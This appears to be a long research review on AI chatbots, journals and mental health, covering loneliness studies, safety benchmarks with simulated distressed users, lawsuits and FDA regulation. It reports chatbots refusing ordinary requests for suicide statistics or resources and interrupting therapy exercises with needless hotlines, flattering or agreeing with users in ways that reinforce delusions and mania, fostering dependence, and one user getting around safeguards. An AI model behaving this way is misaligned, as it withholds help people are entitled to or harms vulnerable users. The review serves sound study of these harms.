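Depression scores fell during the week of chatbot use in the two groups that had started with higher scores. Some of this may be natural recovery, because the researchers had grouped people by those same scores. In one of these groups, depression rose again during the week without the chatbot. Deng and colleagues call this a rebound. It could indicate dependence, or it could mean that people had lost something that was helping them.

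The rebound is too uncertain to support either reading. The group had ten members, and there was no comparison group that kept using the chatbot or never had it. The paper also reports a *Z* of 1.05 with a *p* value of .040, but a *Z* of 1.05 normally gives a *p* value of about .29.

Interviews with 16 other users suggest that experiences vary. Over several months, one user had learned to calm down and organise their thoughts. Another felt comforted while chatting but later realised they would rather talk to the character than to people, which they said "feels bad".

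Companion apps and AI journals are always available, remember what users have told them and respond warmly to distress. But a companion app also plays a character, and Fang and colleagues cite research in which users of the companion app Replika came to feel that it had needs they had to meet. A journal gives users less reason to feel this because it mainly reflects their own writing back to them.

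People also use companion apps in different ways. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Character.AI users to describe their relationship with its chatbots. Of the 331 who were still using them after a year, 42% described a supportive companion, 41% a tool or assistant, 7% an adviser for reflection and support, and 4% a romantic partner. Using a chatbot as an adviser is most like keeping a wellbeing journal, so findings about the average companion user may not apply to people who keep such journals.

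### Does heavy use cause loneliness?

Heavy users may be lonelier because chatbots take up time they would have spent with other people, or people who are already lonely may turn to chatbots more. A breakup or a move to a new city could also cause both loneliness and heavy use.

There is good evidence that many users are lonely to begin with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 90% of students who used a companion chatbot were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students. That study can't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn (2026) came closer in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* by surveying more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year.

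Their results depend on the measure. On a broad scale of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased use did predict more isolation later. The broad-scale result is more convincing because that measure is more stable. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn still takes seriously the possibility that chatbots worsen loneliness.

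Zhang and colleagues examined whether people who use chatbots more spend less time with others. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The estimated effect through reduced in-person time is tiny, a fall in wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in use.

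Even that small effect may not be real, because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey. People may have chatted more because they already saw their friends less. Heavy use at the start did not predict lower wellbeing a year later once the researchers accounted for initial wellbeing and current use.

Experiments can settle the direction of cause and effect because the researchers decide who uses the chatbot. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one with 296 first-year university students. The researchers gave each student one daily task for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

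Other experiments are more favourable to chatbots. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes research by De Freitas, the Flourish adviser, in which AI companions reduced loneliness as much as talking to a person did. Suh and colleagues describe such relief as temporary, so users may feel less lonely after a conversation but not two weeks later. The Flourish trial also found a small reduction in loneliness, but that app encourages contact with other people.

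There is stronger evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots than that chatbots make people lonely. However, the experiments lasted only weeks, and harm to friendships may take longer to appear. The risk may also be greater for people with few social contacts. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among those who sought emotional support from AI companions. But people who feel worse have more reason to seek support, so their lower wellbeing could be a cause of this use rather than a result.

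### Features that keep people coming back

Developers can encourage use with reminders and streaks, and a companion character can plead with a user not to leave. Suh and colleagues cite work that identifies interface patterns likely to prolong use, but identifying a pattern doesn't show how it affects users. None of the trials described so far gave such a feature to some users, withheld it from others and then measured dependence.

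A few studies have tested something similar. Fang and colleagues found that an engaging voice increased the time people spent with ChatGPT. In the Guangzhou experiment, the invitation to come back may have increased people's intention to rely on the chatbot. In *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, Petrova (2026) reports that augmented reality, which makes a companion appear in the user's surroundings, strengthened both the benefit to mental health and the harm to relationships.

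Chatbots may also be less habit-forming than people fear. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion four weeks after the study ended.

There is even less evidence on remedies. A daily time limit might help people who want to use the apps less, but it could also cut someone off in the middle of a bad night. The week without chatbots in *Beyond Her* was a complete break rather than a daily limit, and it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether breaks help.

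Many developers have their chatbots encourage users to contact other people. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the text version of ChatGPT did this more than the voice versions. About 23% of its messages mentioned the value of human connection, and 15% suggested a social activity. Its users were still slightly more dependent than voice users who spent the same amount of time chatting. This gives no sign that the suggestions were enough to prevent dependence, but it doesn't show that they failed, since text and voice differ in many other ways.

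In the UBC experiment, the researchers gave the students who became less lonely a person to text, rather than advice to contact someone. A wellbeing app that put willing users in touch with each other, or helped them write a message to a friend, would come closer to what worked there than one that only recommended seeing people more.

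## Safety tests: how chatbots answer people in distress

Several of the trials described above excluded people at risk of harming themselves, so they provide little evidence about how a chatbot would answer someone in danger. It would be unethical to test this by leaving people in a crisis alone with a chatbot, so researchers test chatbots with invented users.

### How a test is built

Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, tested 18 chatbots with invented teenagers aged 13 to 17. Their method shows the usual steps.

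1. **Clinicians write the cases.** Twelve clinicians helped to design the test. Its 106 scenarios describe the teenager's situation, the people who could help, an opening message and facts that may come out later.
2. **An LLM plays the user.** It follows the clinician's outline but reacts to the chatbot's replies, for up to 20 exchanges.
3. **A second LLM grades the chatbot.** It applies up to 22 criteria, such as whether the chatbot noticed a hint of suicide risk or gave a diagnosis, and marks each as a pass, a partial pass or a fail.
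4. **Clinicians check the grader.** Ten of them graded 30 conversations themselves. The LLM matched their majority view on 91% of judgements, but most of these were only about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 judgements about the quality of a reply, agreement was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Mock and colleagues also copied conversations at important moments. When a chatbot suggested telling a parent, for example, the teenager agreed in one copy and refused in the other. The copies were identical up to that point, so any consistent difference afterwards came from the teenager's answer.

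Simpler tests send a single message and grade the reply. They are cheap and easy to repeat, but they can't reveal a danger that emerges over ten messages. Other tests ask an LLM to judge replies instead of writing them. In RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025), ChatGPT scored close to master's-level counsellors, and Claude did better than people who had just completed suicide intervention training. Recognising a good reply is probably easier than writing one late in a difficult conversation. Futurism describes tests by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in which chatbots often answered clear mental health prompts appropriately in brief exchanges but did much worse in long ones.

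### Too little alarm and too much

A miscalibrated response shows too much or too little concern for the user's actual risk. For example, a user might write, "I'm tired of being a burden to everyone", and the chatbot might answer that things will get better without asking whether the user is in danger. *TherapyProbe* (2026) includes this pattern in its list of 23 and recommends that chatbots assess the risk before offering reassurance.

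Suppose a user writes, "I cried all evening because my cat died", and the chatbot gives a hotline number and ends the conversation. It has treated ordinary grief as an emergency, and the user may be less willing to confide in anyone next time.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) built its tests from documented cases. In four leading LLMs, it found both failures, which it calls "empathy without discernment" and "refusal without engagement".

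Too much caution can also keep help from people who need it. In a 2025 comparison of three chatbots, summarised in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), Gemini would not give the annual number of suicides in the United States, and ChatGPT would not name online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts.

In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in therapy exercises. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for trauma, patients deliberately revisit a painful memory. The LLMs interrupted this by calming the patient, offering false reassurance or inserting crisis hotline numbers. All four scored at least 0.91 out of 1 for acknowledging the patient's feelings, but in the most severe cases three of them scored 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness. An unsupervised journal shouldn't offer prolonged exposure anyway, but the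 problem also appeared in ordinary CBT exercises, where one model's completeness score fell from 92% to 71% when the thoughts it had to question became more severe. Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, which is plausible, but tests of finished models can't establish the cause.

People who use chatbots for support have mixed views of refusals. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, asked 32 users and 21 mental health professionals to rate examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users' ratings averaged 3.6 and professionals' 4.1, both close to the neutral midpoint. The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly post bad experiences, so typical refusals might get better ratings.

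### When a reply fits the tone but not the person

A user might write that they have slept three hours a night all week, have never felt better and are about to quit their job to start a company. Sentiment analysis would score this message as very positive. A formula that Heffner and colleagues fitted to GPT-4's replies predicts that a user with a tone of 9 out of 10 gets a reply with a tone of about 9.2. Most people with good news welcome such enthusiasm. But little sleep, great confidence and urgency are also signs of mania, and an enthusiastic reply may encourage a decision the user later regrets. A better reply would ask about the lack of sleep and suggest waiting before resigning.

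Sudden calm is harder to judge. Someone who has written despairing entries for weeks may write that they finally feel at peace. Often they do feel better, but clinicians treat abrupt calm after long despair as a possible warning sign, because a person may feel relief after deciding to end their life. The new entry alone isn't enough to tell which is true, and a mood chart would show a recovery in both cases. A chatbot would have to consider the earlier entries and ask what had changed.

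### The 810 conversations

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues used a test called SIM-VAIL to examine whether supportive replies make such vulnerabilities worse (*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Nature Medicine, 2026).

The researchers created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, playing down symptoms or getting permission for something risky. Each simulated user had three conversations of up to ten exchanges with each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. An LLM scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

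Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They rose as conversations went on, fastest in mania and psychosis. Conversations about psychosis and mania tended towards overt harms, while those about depression and insecure attachment tended towards dependence, avoidance and empty reassurance. Scores were lower when simulated users without a vulnerability pursued the same aims. A chatbot's agreement may therefore do more damage to someone who is losing touch with reality than to a healthy adult, who may only become more stubborn.

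The models' averages differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. All nine models are now more than a year old.

Weilnhammer and colleagues report averages instead of an overall failure rate, but their follow-up experiment allows a rough count. In 518 of the 810 conversations (64%), the chatbot gave a reply that scored at least 7 and the conversation then continued. A figure caption gives 482 conversations instead, which would be 60%. The LLM playing the user was instructed to provoke a failure and could end the conversation once it had succeeded, so these figures don't mean that most real conversations go wrong. The University of Oxford warns against reading the results as rates in ordinary use.

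The scores also depend on what counts as concerning, and doctors disagree about that. When 27 doctors rated a sample of replies, their ratings correlated 0.49 with the LLM's but only 0.41 with each other's. The LLM is therefore about as good a judge as one doctor, but small differences between chatbots' scores mean little. Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot, paid for these ratings, employs the senior author and pays the lead author as a consultant. None of the nine models was Microsoft's.

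### Scores for newer models

In an earlier study, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore, Grabb and colleagues found that LLMs expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking. According to DHInsights, the team concluded that no AI system could meet the demands of therapy, even with ideal instructions.

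Newer models do better on at least one simple test, CARE, which the journaling company Rosebud built to find out which models were safe to use in its own product. *Introducing CARE* describes five single messages that hint at self-harm or disguise it, each sent ten times to 41 models. An LLM scores the replies from 0 to 8. A reply with information that someone could use for self-harm counts as a critical failure, even if it also includes a crisis line.

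| Model | Critical failures in 50 replies | Average score (0–8) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 40% | 2.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18% | 6.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0% | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 6.4 |
| Grok 4 | 60% | 2.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 7.4 |

The improvement is large, but five messages make a very narrow test. Eleven models have a failure rate of exactly 20%, which is what a model gets if it fails one message every time and passes the other four. Rosebud has also published some of the messages, so developers could train on them. CARE tests the underlying models without the instructions and checks in Rosebud's journal, so it doesn't show how safe the journal is, but Rosebud benefits from looking careful whether or not the journal is safe.

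*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), from the mental health company Spring Health, tests chatbots in whole conversations about suicide risk. An LLM plays 100 invented users, ten of whom are at no risk. A second LLM then answers up to 35 questions about whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and kept to the limits of an AI. The test rates a missed danger as "high potential for harm" but a false alarm only as "suboptimal". This ranking makes sense for suicide, but it gives developers a reason to accept many false alarms.

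In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked an earlier version with 90 conversations involving GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Six clinicians chose the worst rating 24% of the time. According to the LLM judge's ratings, chatbots failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe in half of the conversations. The four LLMs tested as judges missed 15% to 23% of the failures that the clinicians considered most harmful, so an automatic score can make a chatbot look somewhat safer than it is.

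All the researchers and clinicians in that study worked for Spring Health, which also sells a product that scores well on the test. In *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, Mathew, the company's chief product officer, reports that the product's score rose from 76 to 82 out of 100 after the company studied its first result and made improvements. He recommends such products over general chatbots, but Spring Health's AI has a narrower job than ChatGPT, since it prepares people for their first session with a therapist. Belli and colleagues themselves warn that companies could tune a product to the test or report only their best results.

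SAFE-Teen reports the worst results for current models. Without special instructions, they failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria overall, ranging from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A chatbot failed a criterion if it fell short in any version of a scenario, so the share of bad replies is lower. The failure rate was 52% where a teenager hinted at suicide and about 75% where self-harm came up. In one example, Grok 4.7, which had no critical failures on CARE, decided not to ask even though its written reasoning included that the teenager was still thinking about self-harm.

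Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports the same weakness with hints in six other models, which handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases in 300 role plays. The startup Mpathic designed that test and, according to GeekWire, helps AI companies check their models, so it gains if they need more checking. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a study of 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care, in which even chatbots built for support fell short.

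### Which safeguards help?

**Instructions to the chatbot.** Mock and colleagues repeated every scenario with a prompt that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to put safety first, avoid emotional dependence and encourage support from other people. The overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures on indirect suicide risk stayed at 52%. Instructions seem to reduce behaviour they name more than they help the chatbot notice indirect signs of risk.

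Chatbots often failed even when they noticed a risk. When they missed the risk in their written reasoning, 66% of replies failed. When they noticed it but didn't plan every necessary step, 58% failed, compared with 14% when they planned them all. Some of the gap between 58% and 14% may exist because easy cases are easier to plan for, but it suggests that a fixed list of steps could help more than better detection alone.

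**Separate risk classifiers** check messages independently of the chatbot. The classifier in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) raised 82 false alarms and missed 43 crisis messages on a dataset from the health technology company Verily. As with any crisis flag, a larger share of the alarms would be false where crises are rarer. The test covered detection but not what the user reads after an alarm, which matters just as much.

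**Fixed crisis messages.** ChatGPT Health, a medical version of ChatGPT launched in January 2026, displays a prewritten alert when it detects a suicide risk. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, an article in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York found the alerts appeared inconsistently, even when users described specific plans.

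Chatbots now almost always refer people in distress to outside help at least once. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations. When a user disclosed suicidal thoughts, the first reply recommended outside help 99.7% of the time. The user then declined that recommendation up to ten times.

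After that, the chatbots differed in how long they kept recommending outside help. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer one stopped sooner. Chatbots that stopped sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's source of support.

The Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked once the subject had changed. But persistence alone isn't a good measure of safety, since repeating a hotline number ten times may drive a user away. Chatbots asked what was stopping the person from seeking outside help, such as cost, shame or a bad experience, in only 2% of the replies that urged it. Suicide prevention training teaches laypeople to work through such obstacles. Nepal and colleagues point out that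 only a minority of people who see a crisis line's details in an online search go on to call, so an app that counts every hotline number it displays as help given will overestimate its effect.

**Correcting a bad reply.** Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies scored about 0.4 points lower on the ten-point scale, and the difference lasted for at least five exchanges. Because one correction helps only a little, an app would probably have to check every reply.

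### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

In SIM-VAIL, doctors rated 80% of the simulated messages as broadly plausible or genuine. In the check of VERA-MH, clinicians gave the simulated users 3.4 out of 5 for how realistic they seemed as people with mental health problems, and 2.9 for how realistically they communicated. Some clinicians found the simulated users repetitive. Clinicians reviewed the simulated teenagers in SAFE-Teen, but no real teenagers reviewed them.

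The simulated users in VERA-MH were also poor at concealing suicidal thoughts when instructed to. Their instructions set how openly they should discuss these thoughts, but clinicians' ratings matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. This matters because people often conceal suicidal thoughts, and chatbots fail most often when users only hint at them. In Nepal and colleagues' study, every user declined help in the same scripted words, whereas a real person might hesitate, explain or change their mind.

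Even a realistic test conversation may not predict how often a chatbot fails in use. Most of these tests send messages straight to the model, without the instructions, memory and safety checks that an app adds. A journaling app could be safer than its underlying model because it has a good crisis filter, or less safe because months of stored entries influence the reply.

Records of real conversations avoid some of these problems. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with a purpose-built mental health system and put the rate of missed suicide and self-harm risk at about half a percent or less. That is far below the failure rates in SAFE-Teen, but the figures aren't comparable because SAFE-Teen deliberately uses difficult cases and requires much more than a crisis response, and the audit studied a different product. The audit also can't show what happened to people who never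 mentioned their suicidal thoughts.

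## Case reports, lawsuits and regulation

Safety tests show what a chatbot writes, but not what happens to the person who reads it. Case reports and lawsuits start with someone who came to harm and examine the messages that came before. One well-documented case can prove that a harm is possible, and a full chat log can show the order of events, such as whether a delusion began before the chatbot encouraged it. Neither can show how often the harm happens, or what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot.

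Many such cases would occur even if chatbots had no effect on suicide. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted about 49,000 suicides in the United States in 2023, and about half of US adults now use chatbots. At that rate, thousands of the people who die by suicide each year would have used a chatbot, and some would have confided in it.

Benefits are harder to document than harms because a prevented suicide doesn't lead to a lawsuit. Maples and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty said, without being asked, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. As with the reports of harm, nobody knows what the users would have done without the app.

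### Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot built to prevent eating disorders. Its designers wrote its replies in advance. In a randomised trial with 700 women at risk, it slightly reduced concerns about weight and shape compared with a waitlist. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association offered Tessa on its website while preparing to close its telephone helpline. That May, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder published replies in which Tessa recommended losing weight, which can be dangerous for someone with the illness. The association took Tessa offline.

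Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a feature that generated replies with AI. Cass said its contract allowed this, while the association said nobody had consulted it. The chatbot the public used was therefore different from the scripted one tested in the trial. The published replies show that Tessa gave harmful advice, but not how many users received it or whether anyone's illness got worse.

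### Delusions in clinical reports

*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis. She was taking a prescribed stimulant and had not slept for about a day and a half when she asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose chatbot, whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot first warned that it could not replace him, but later described "digital resurrection tools" and told her she wasn't crazy. She came to believe she could communicate with her brother, and needed hospital treatment.

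The doctors had the chat logs, so they could see the chatbot encouraging the belief as it formed, which is what the theory of belief amplification predicts. But lack of sleep and stimulants can both contribute to psychosis, and the patient was also grieving. She relapsed three months later, after stopping her antipsychotic medication, restarting the stimulant, losing sleep and returning to the chatbot. Because these changes happened together, we can't tell from the relapse which of them mattered.

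In another clinical report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several influences on the patient's behaviour, mental state and engagement with treatment, rather than the primary cause. They recommend that clinicians ask patients which chatbots they use and how often, and consider a plan for restricting access during acute psychosis.

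Harm can also build gradually. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes clinicians' concern about a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. Some sleep badly, withdraw from other people or use the chatbot compulsively, even when no message is plainly unsafe. A crisis flag that checks one message at a time would probably miss this kind of decline.

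### Lawsuits over suicides

In the best-known early lawsuit, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to make him dependent and had failed to protect him when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The company expressed sorrow, pointed to its safety features and argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' output.

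In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. This early in a case, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim, so the judge did not find that the chatbot had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court will decide in this case whether it did. By then, Character.AI had stopped minors from having open-ended chats.

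The Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in August 2025, concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. Their 16-year-old son had first used it for schoolwork. They allege that it became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him harmful information. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company didn't step in.

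OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. In its reply to the court, the company argued that the boy had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use by getting around the safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' figures could be accurate, in which case the software detected the danger and the chatbot recommended help, but neither brought another person into the conversation.

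A death can raise similar questions without a lawsuit. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, parents or best friend. Her case can't show whether she would have told someone else if the chatbot hadn't existed.

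By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission. A 2026 lawsuit alleges that Google's Gemini drove a man to suicide. These are accusations, and the number of lawsuits also depends on how many people use each product and whether families can find the chat logs.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

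On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They coordinated but filed separately in their own state courts, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They say it reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends, as Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports.

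These are consumer protection cases, so they depend largely on whether OpenAI misled people about safety. A state might prove that without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, and still win. The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would force OpenAI to change ChatGPT.

In its reply, OpenAI cites parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). An average is a poor guide to the small group that uses a chatbot heavily for emotional support. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media doubts that OpenAI knows which of its users are minors.

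The allegations may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. The states respond that it is not at all clear that the current version is less dangerous.

| Case | Kind of chatbot | What is on record |
|---|---|---|
| Tessa | Purpose-built wellbeing chatbot | Published replies; the association withdrew it |
| Woman with new psychosis | General (GPT-4o) | Clinical report based on chat logs |
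| Garcia v. Character.AI | Companion | Allegations, early ruling, settlement |
| Raine v. OpenAI | General (ChatGPT) | Allegations and the company's denial |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | General (ChatGPT) | Allegations and the company's reply |

Only Tessa was a wellbeing product, and none of these cases involved an AI journal. This doesn't show that journals are safer, since far fewer people use them. JCOTS considers it unhelpful for policy to distinguish companion chatbots from general ones, because the risks come from the underlying models and features such as sycophancy. An AI journal built on the same models could share some of those risks. But a lawsuit about months of conversation with ChatGPT is weak evidence about an app that answers one diary entry a day.

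### 119 papers and no rate of harm

Research hasn't established how common these harms are. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, included 119 papers from five databases and other sources. They counted 22 kinds of risk and harm, from suicide and psychosis to misuse of data and the sudden shutdown of a service. The list comes only from the 32 papers that discuss harms in general without new data, so it shows what experts worry about and can't be used to estimate how often users are harmed. Privacy was the most common worry, in 13 of the 32 papers, followed by false information and bias, in 12 each.

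The evidence for each kind of harm differs in quality:

| Topic | Papers | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Argument and opinion |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Tests with invented users or questions (18 papers) |
| Relying on chatbots for thinking | 15 | Surveys and correlations, with three experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | Correlations at one point in time (19 papers) |
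| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Theory (six papers) and one test of chatbots |

The strongest evidence is on schoolwork and other thinking tasks, where a few experiments found that people performed worse after handing work to a chatbot. One study in the review surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. This fits the evidence that people often turn to chatbots because they already feel bad.

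Diel and colleagues found only one survey with evidence on how often regular users of chatbots for mental health support come across harmful content, and it suggested that this is rare. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress, such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. That estimate comes from the company's own classifiers and includes people in distress whether or not ChatGPT harmed them.

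The review excluded studies of benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. The reviewers didn't grade the quality of individual studies, and their agreement about which papers to include was only moderate (0.44, where 1 is perfect). A randomised trial designed to cause harm would be unethical, so better estimates of harm will have to come from long-term studies, real chat records and trials that count harmful side effects properly.

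### Wellness product or medical device?

In the United States, the first legal question is whether a chatbot is a medical device. The law excludes software from this category if it is intended only to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore looks mainly at what a product is for, and the company's claims are important evidence of that. Claims to promote relaxation or manage stress count as wellness claims, according to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026).

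An AI journal marketed to help people "reflect and manage stress" would probably count as a wellness product and could launch without FDA review. If a company marketed nearly the same journal as a treatment for depression, it would be a medical device and would normally need evidence before launch. The wellness version may still attract people with depression, who would use it in much the same way.

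Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* argues that everyday use undermines the test of intended use. At the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2025, Diana Zuckerman of the research centre NCHR said that a person with a mild problem can quickly move into a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness app Ash, defended the current approach. He said that a well-designed app could remain low-risk, and that Ash repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose them and that they need professional care alongside it. Disclaimers clarify what a company promises, but Zuckerman pointed out that people who avoid therapy may ignore them.

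No chatbot had FDA authorisation for mental health care as of November 2026, according to GAO. Two companies advertise that the FDA has given their chatbots a designation that speeds up review, but the designation doesn't mean the agency will authorise them.

### The evidence FDA's advisers asked for

The advisory committee discussed a hypothetical LLM therapist that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression who refused ordinary therapy. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records broad support for better access to care, but with demanding conditions. The committee said patients should first have a full medical evaluation and a plan for what to do if they get worse. It said trials should include people like the eventual patients, measure outcomes that suit their condition, and count harmful events and missed warning signs.

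The committee also doubted that waitlists were good comparison groups. John Torous, a psychiatrist on the panel and a co-author of the review of 119 papers, suggested comparing a chatbot with medication, a walk or a conversation about something non-medical, according to Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*.

The panel wanted more evidence for a version sold without a prescription. Members asked for long trials by independent researchers, and possibly proof that the chatbot worked as well without a human as with one. One member, Ray Dorsey, wanted years of safety data on thousands of people. Others wanted to limit such a product to mild depression. The panel was most worried about children, and wanted separate trials for them and designs suited to each age group.

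Public Citizen, a consumer group, wants at least two well-designed randomised trials before the FDA approves a therapy chatbot, according to its newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. The published trials fall well short of this standard. The makers of Therabot and Limbic Care ran their own trials. Therabot's lasted eight weeks and compared the chatbot with a waitlist, and Limbic Care's lasted six weeks.

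Updates also cause problems, as Tessa's did. A company can change a chatbot after its trial, or its supplier can replace the underlying model. Under an FDA procedure, a company describes in advance the changes it plans and how it will test them. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records little agreement among speakers on whether this is enough. Researchers from MIT wanted outsiders to have access to chatbots so they could test them continuously, while Zuckerman thought it nearly impossible to evaluate a product that keeps changing. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen warned that FDA authorisation could also make it harder for injured users to sue.

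In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for comments. It received hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The paper proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that broadly supports the idea. A journaling chatbot would be hard to place on such a scale, because a poor reply matters little if the entry is about a dull day but could do serious harm if the entry is suicidal.

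### State laws on therapy and crises

JCOTS reports that 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, while Congress was still debating several bills. New York's law, the first, requires companion chatbots to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm. California requires operators to have a protocol for keeping their chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content. For minors, it also requires a notice that the chatbot isn't human and a reminder every three hours to take a break.

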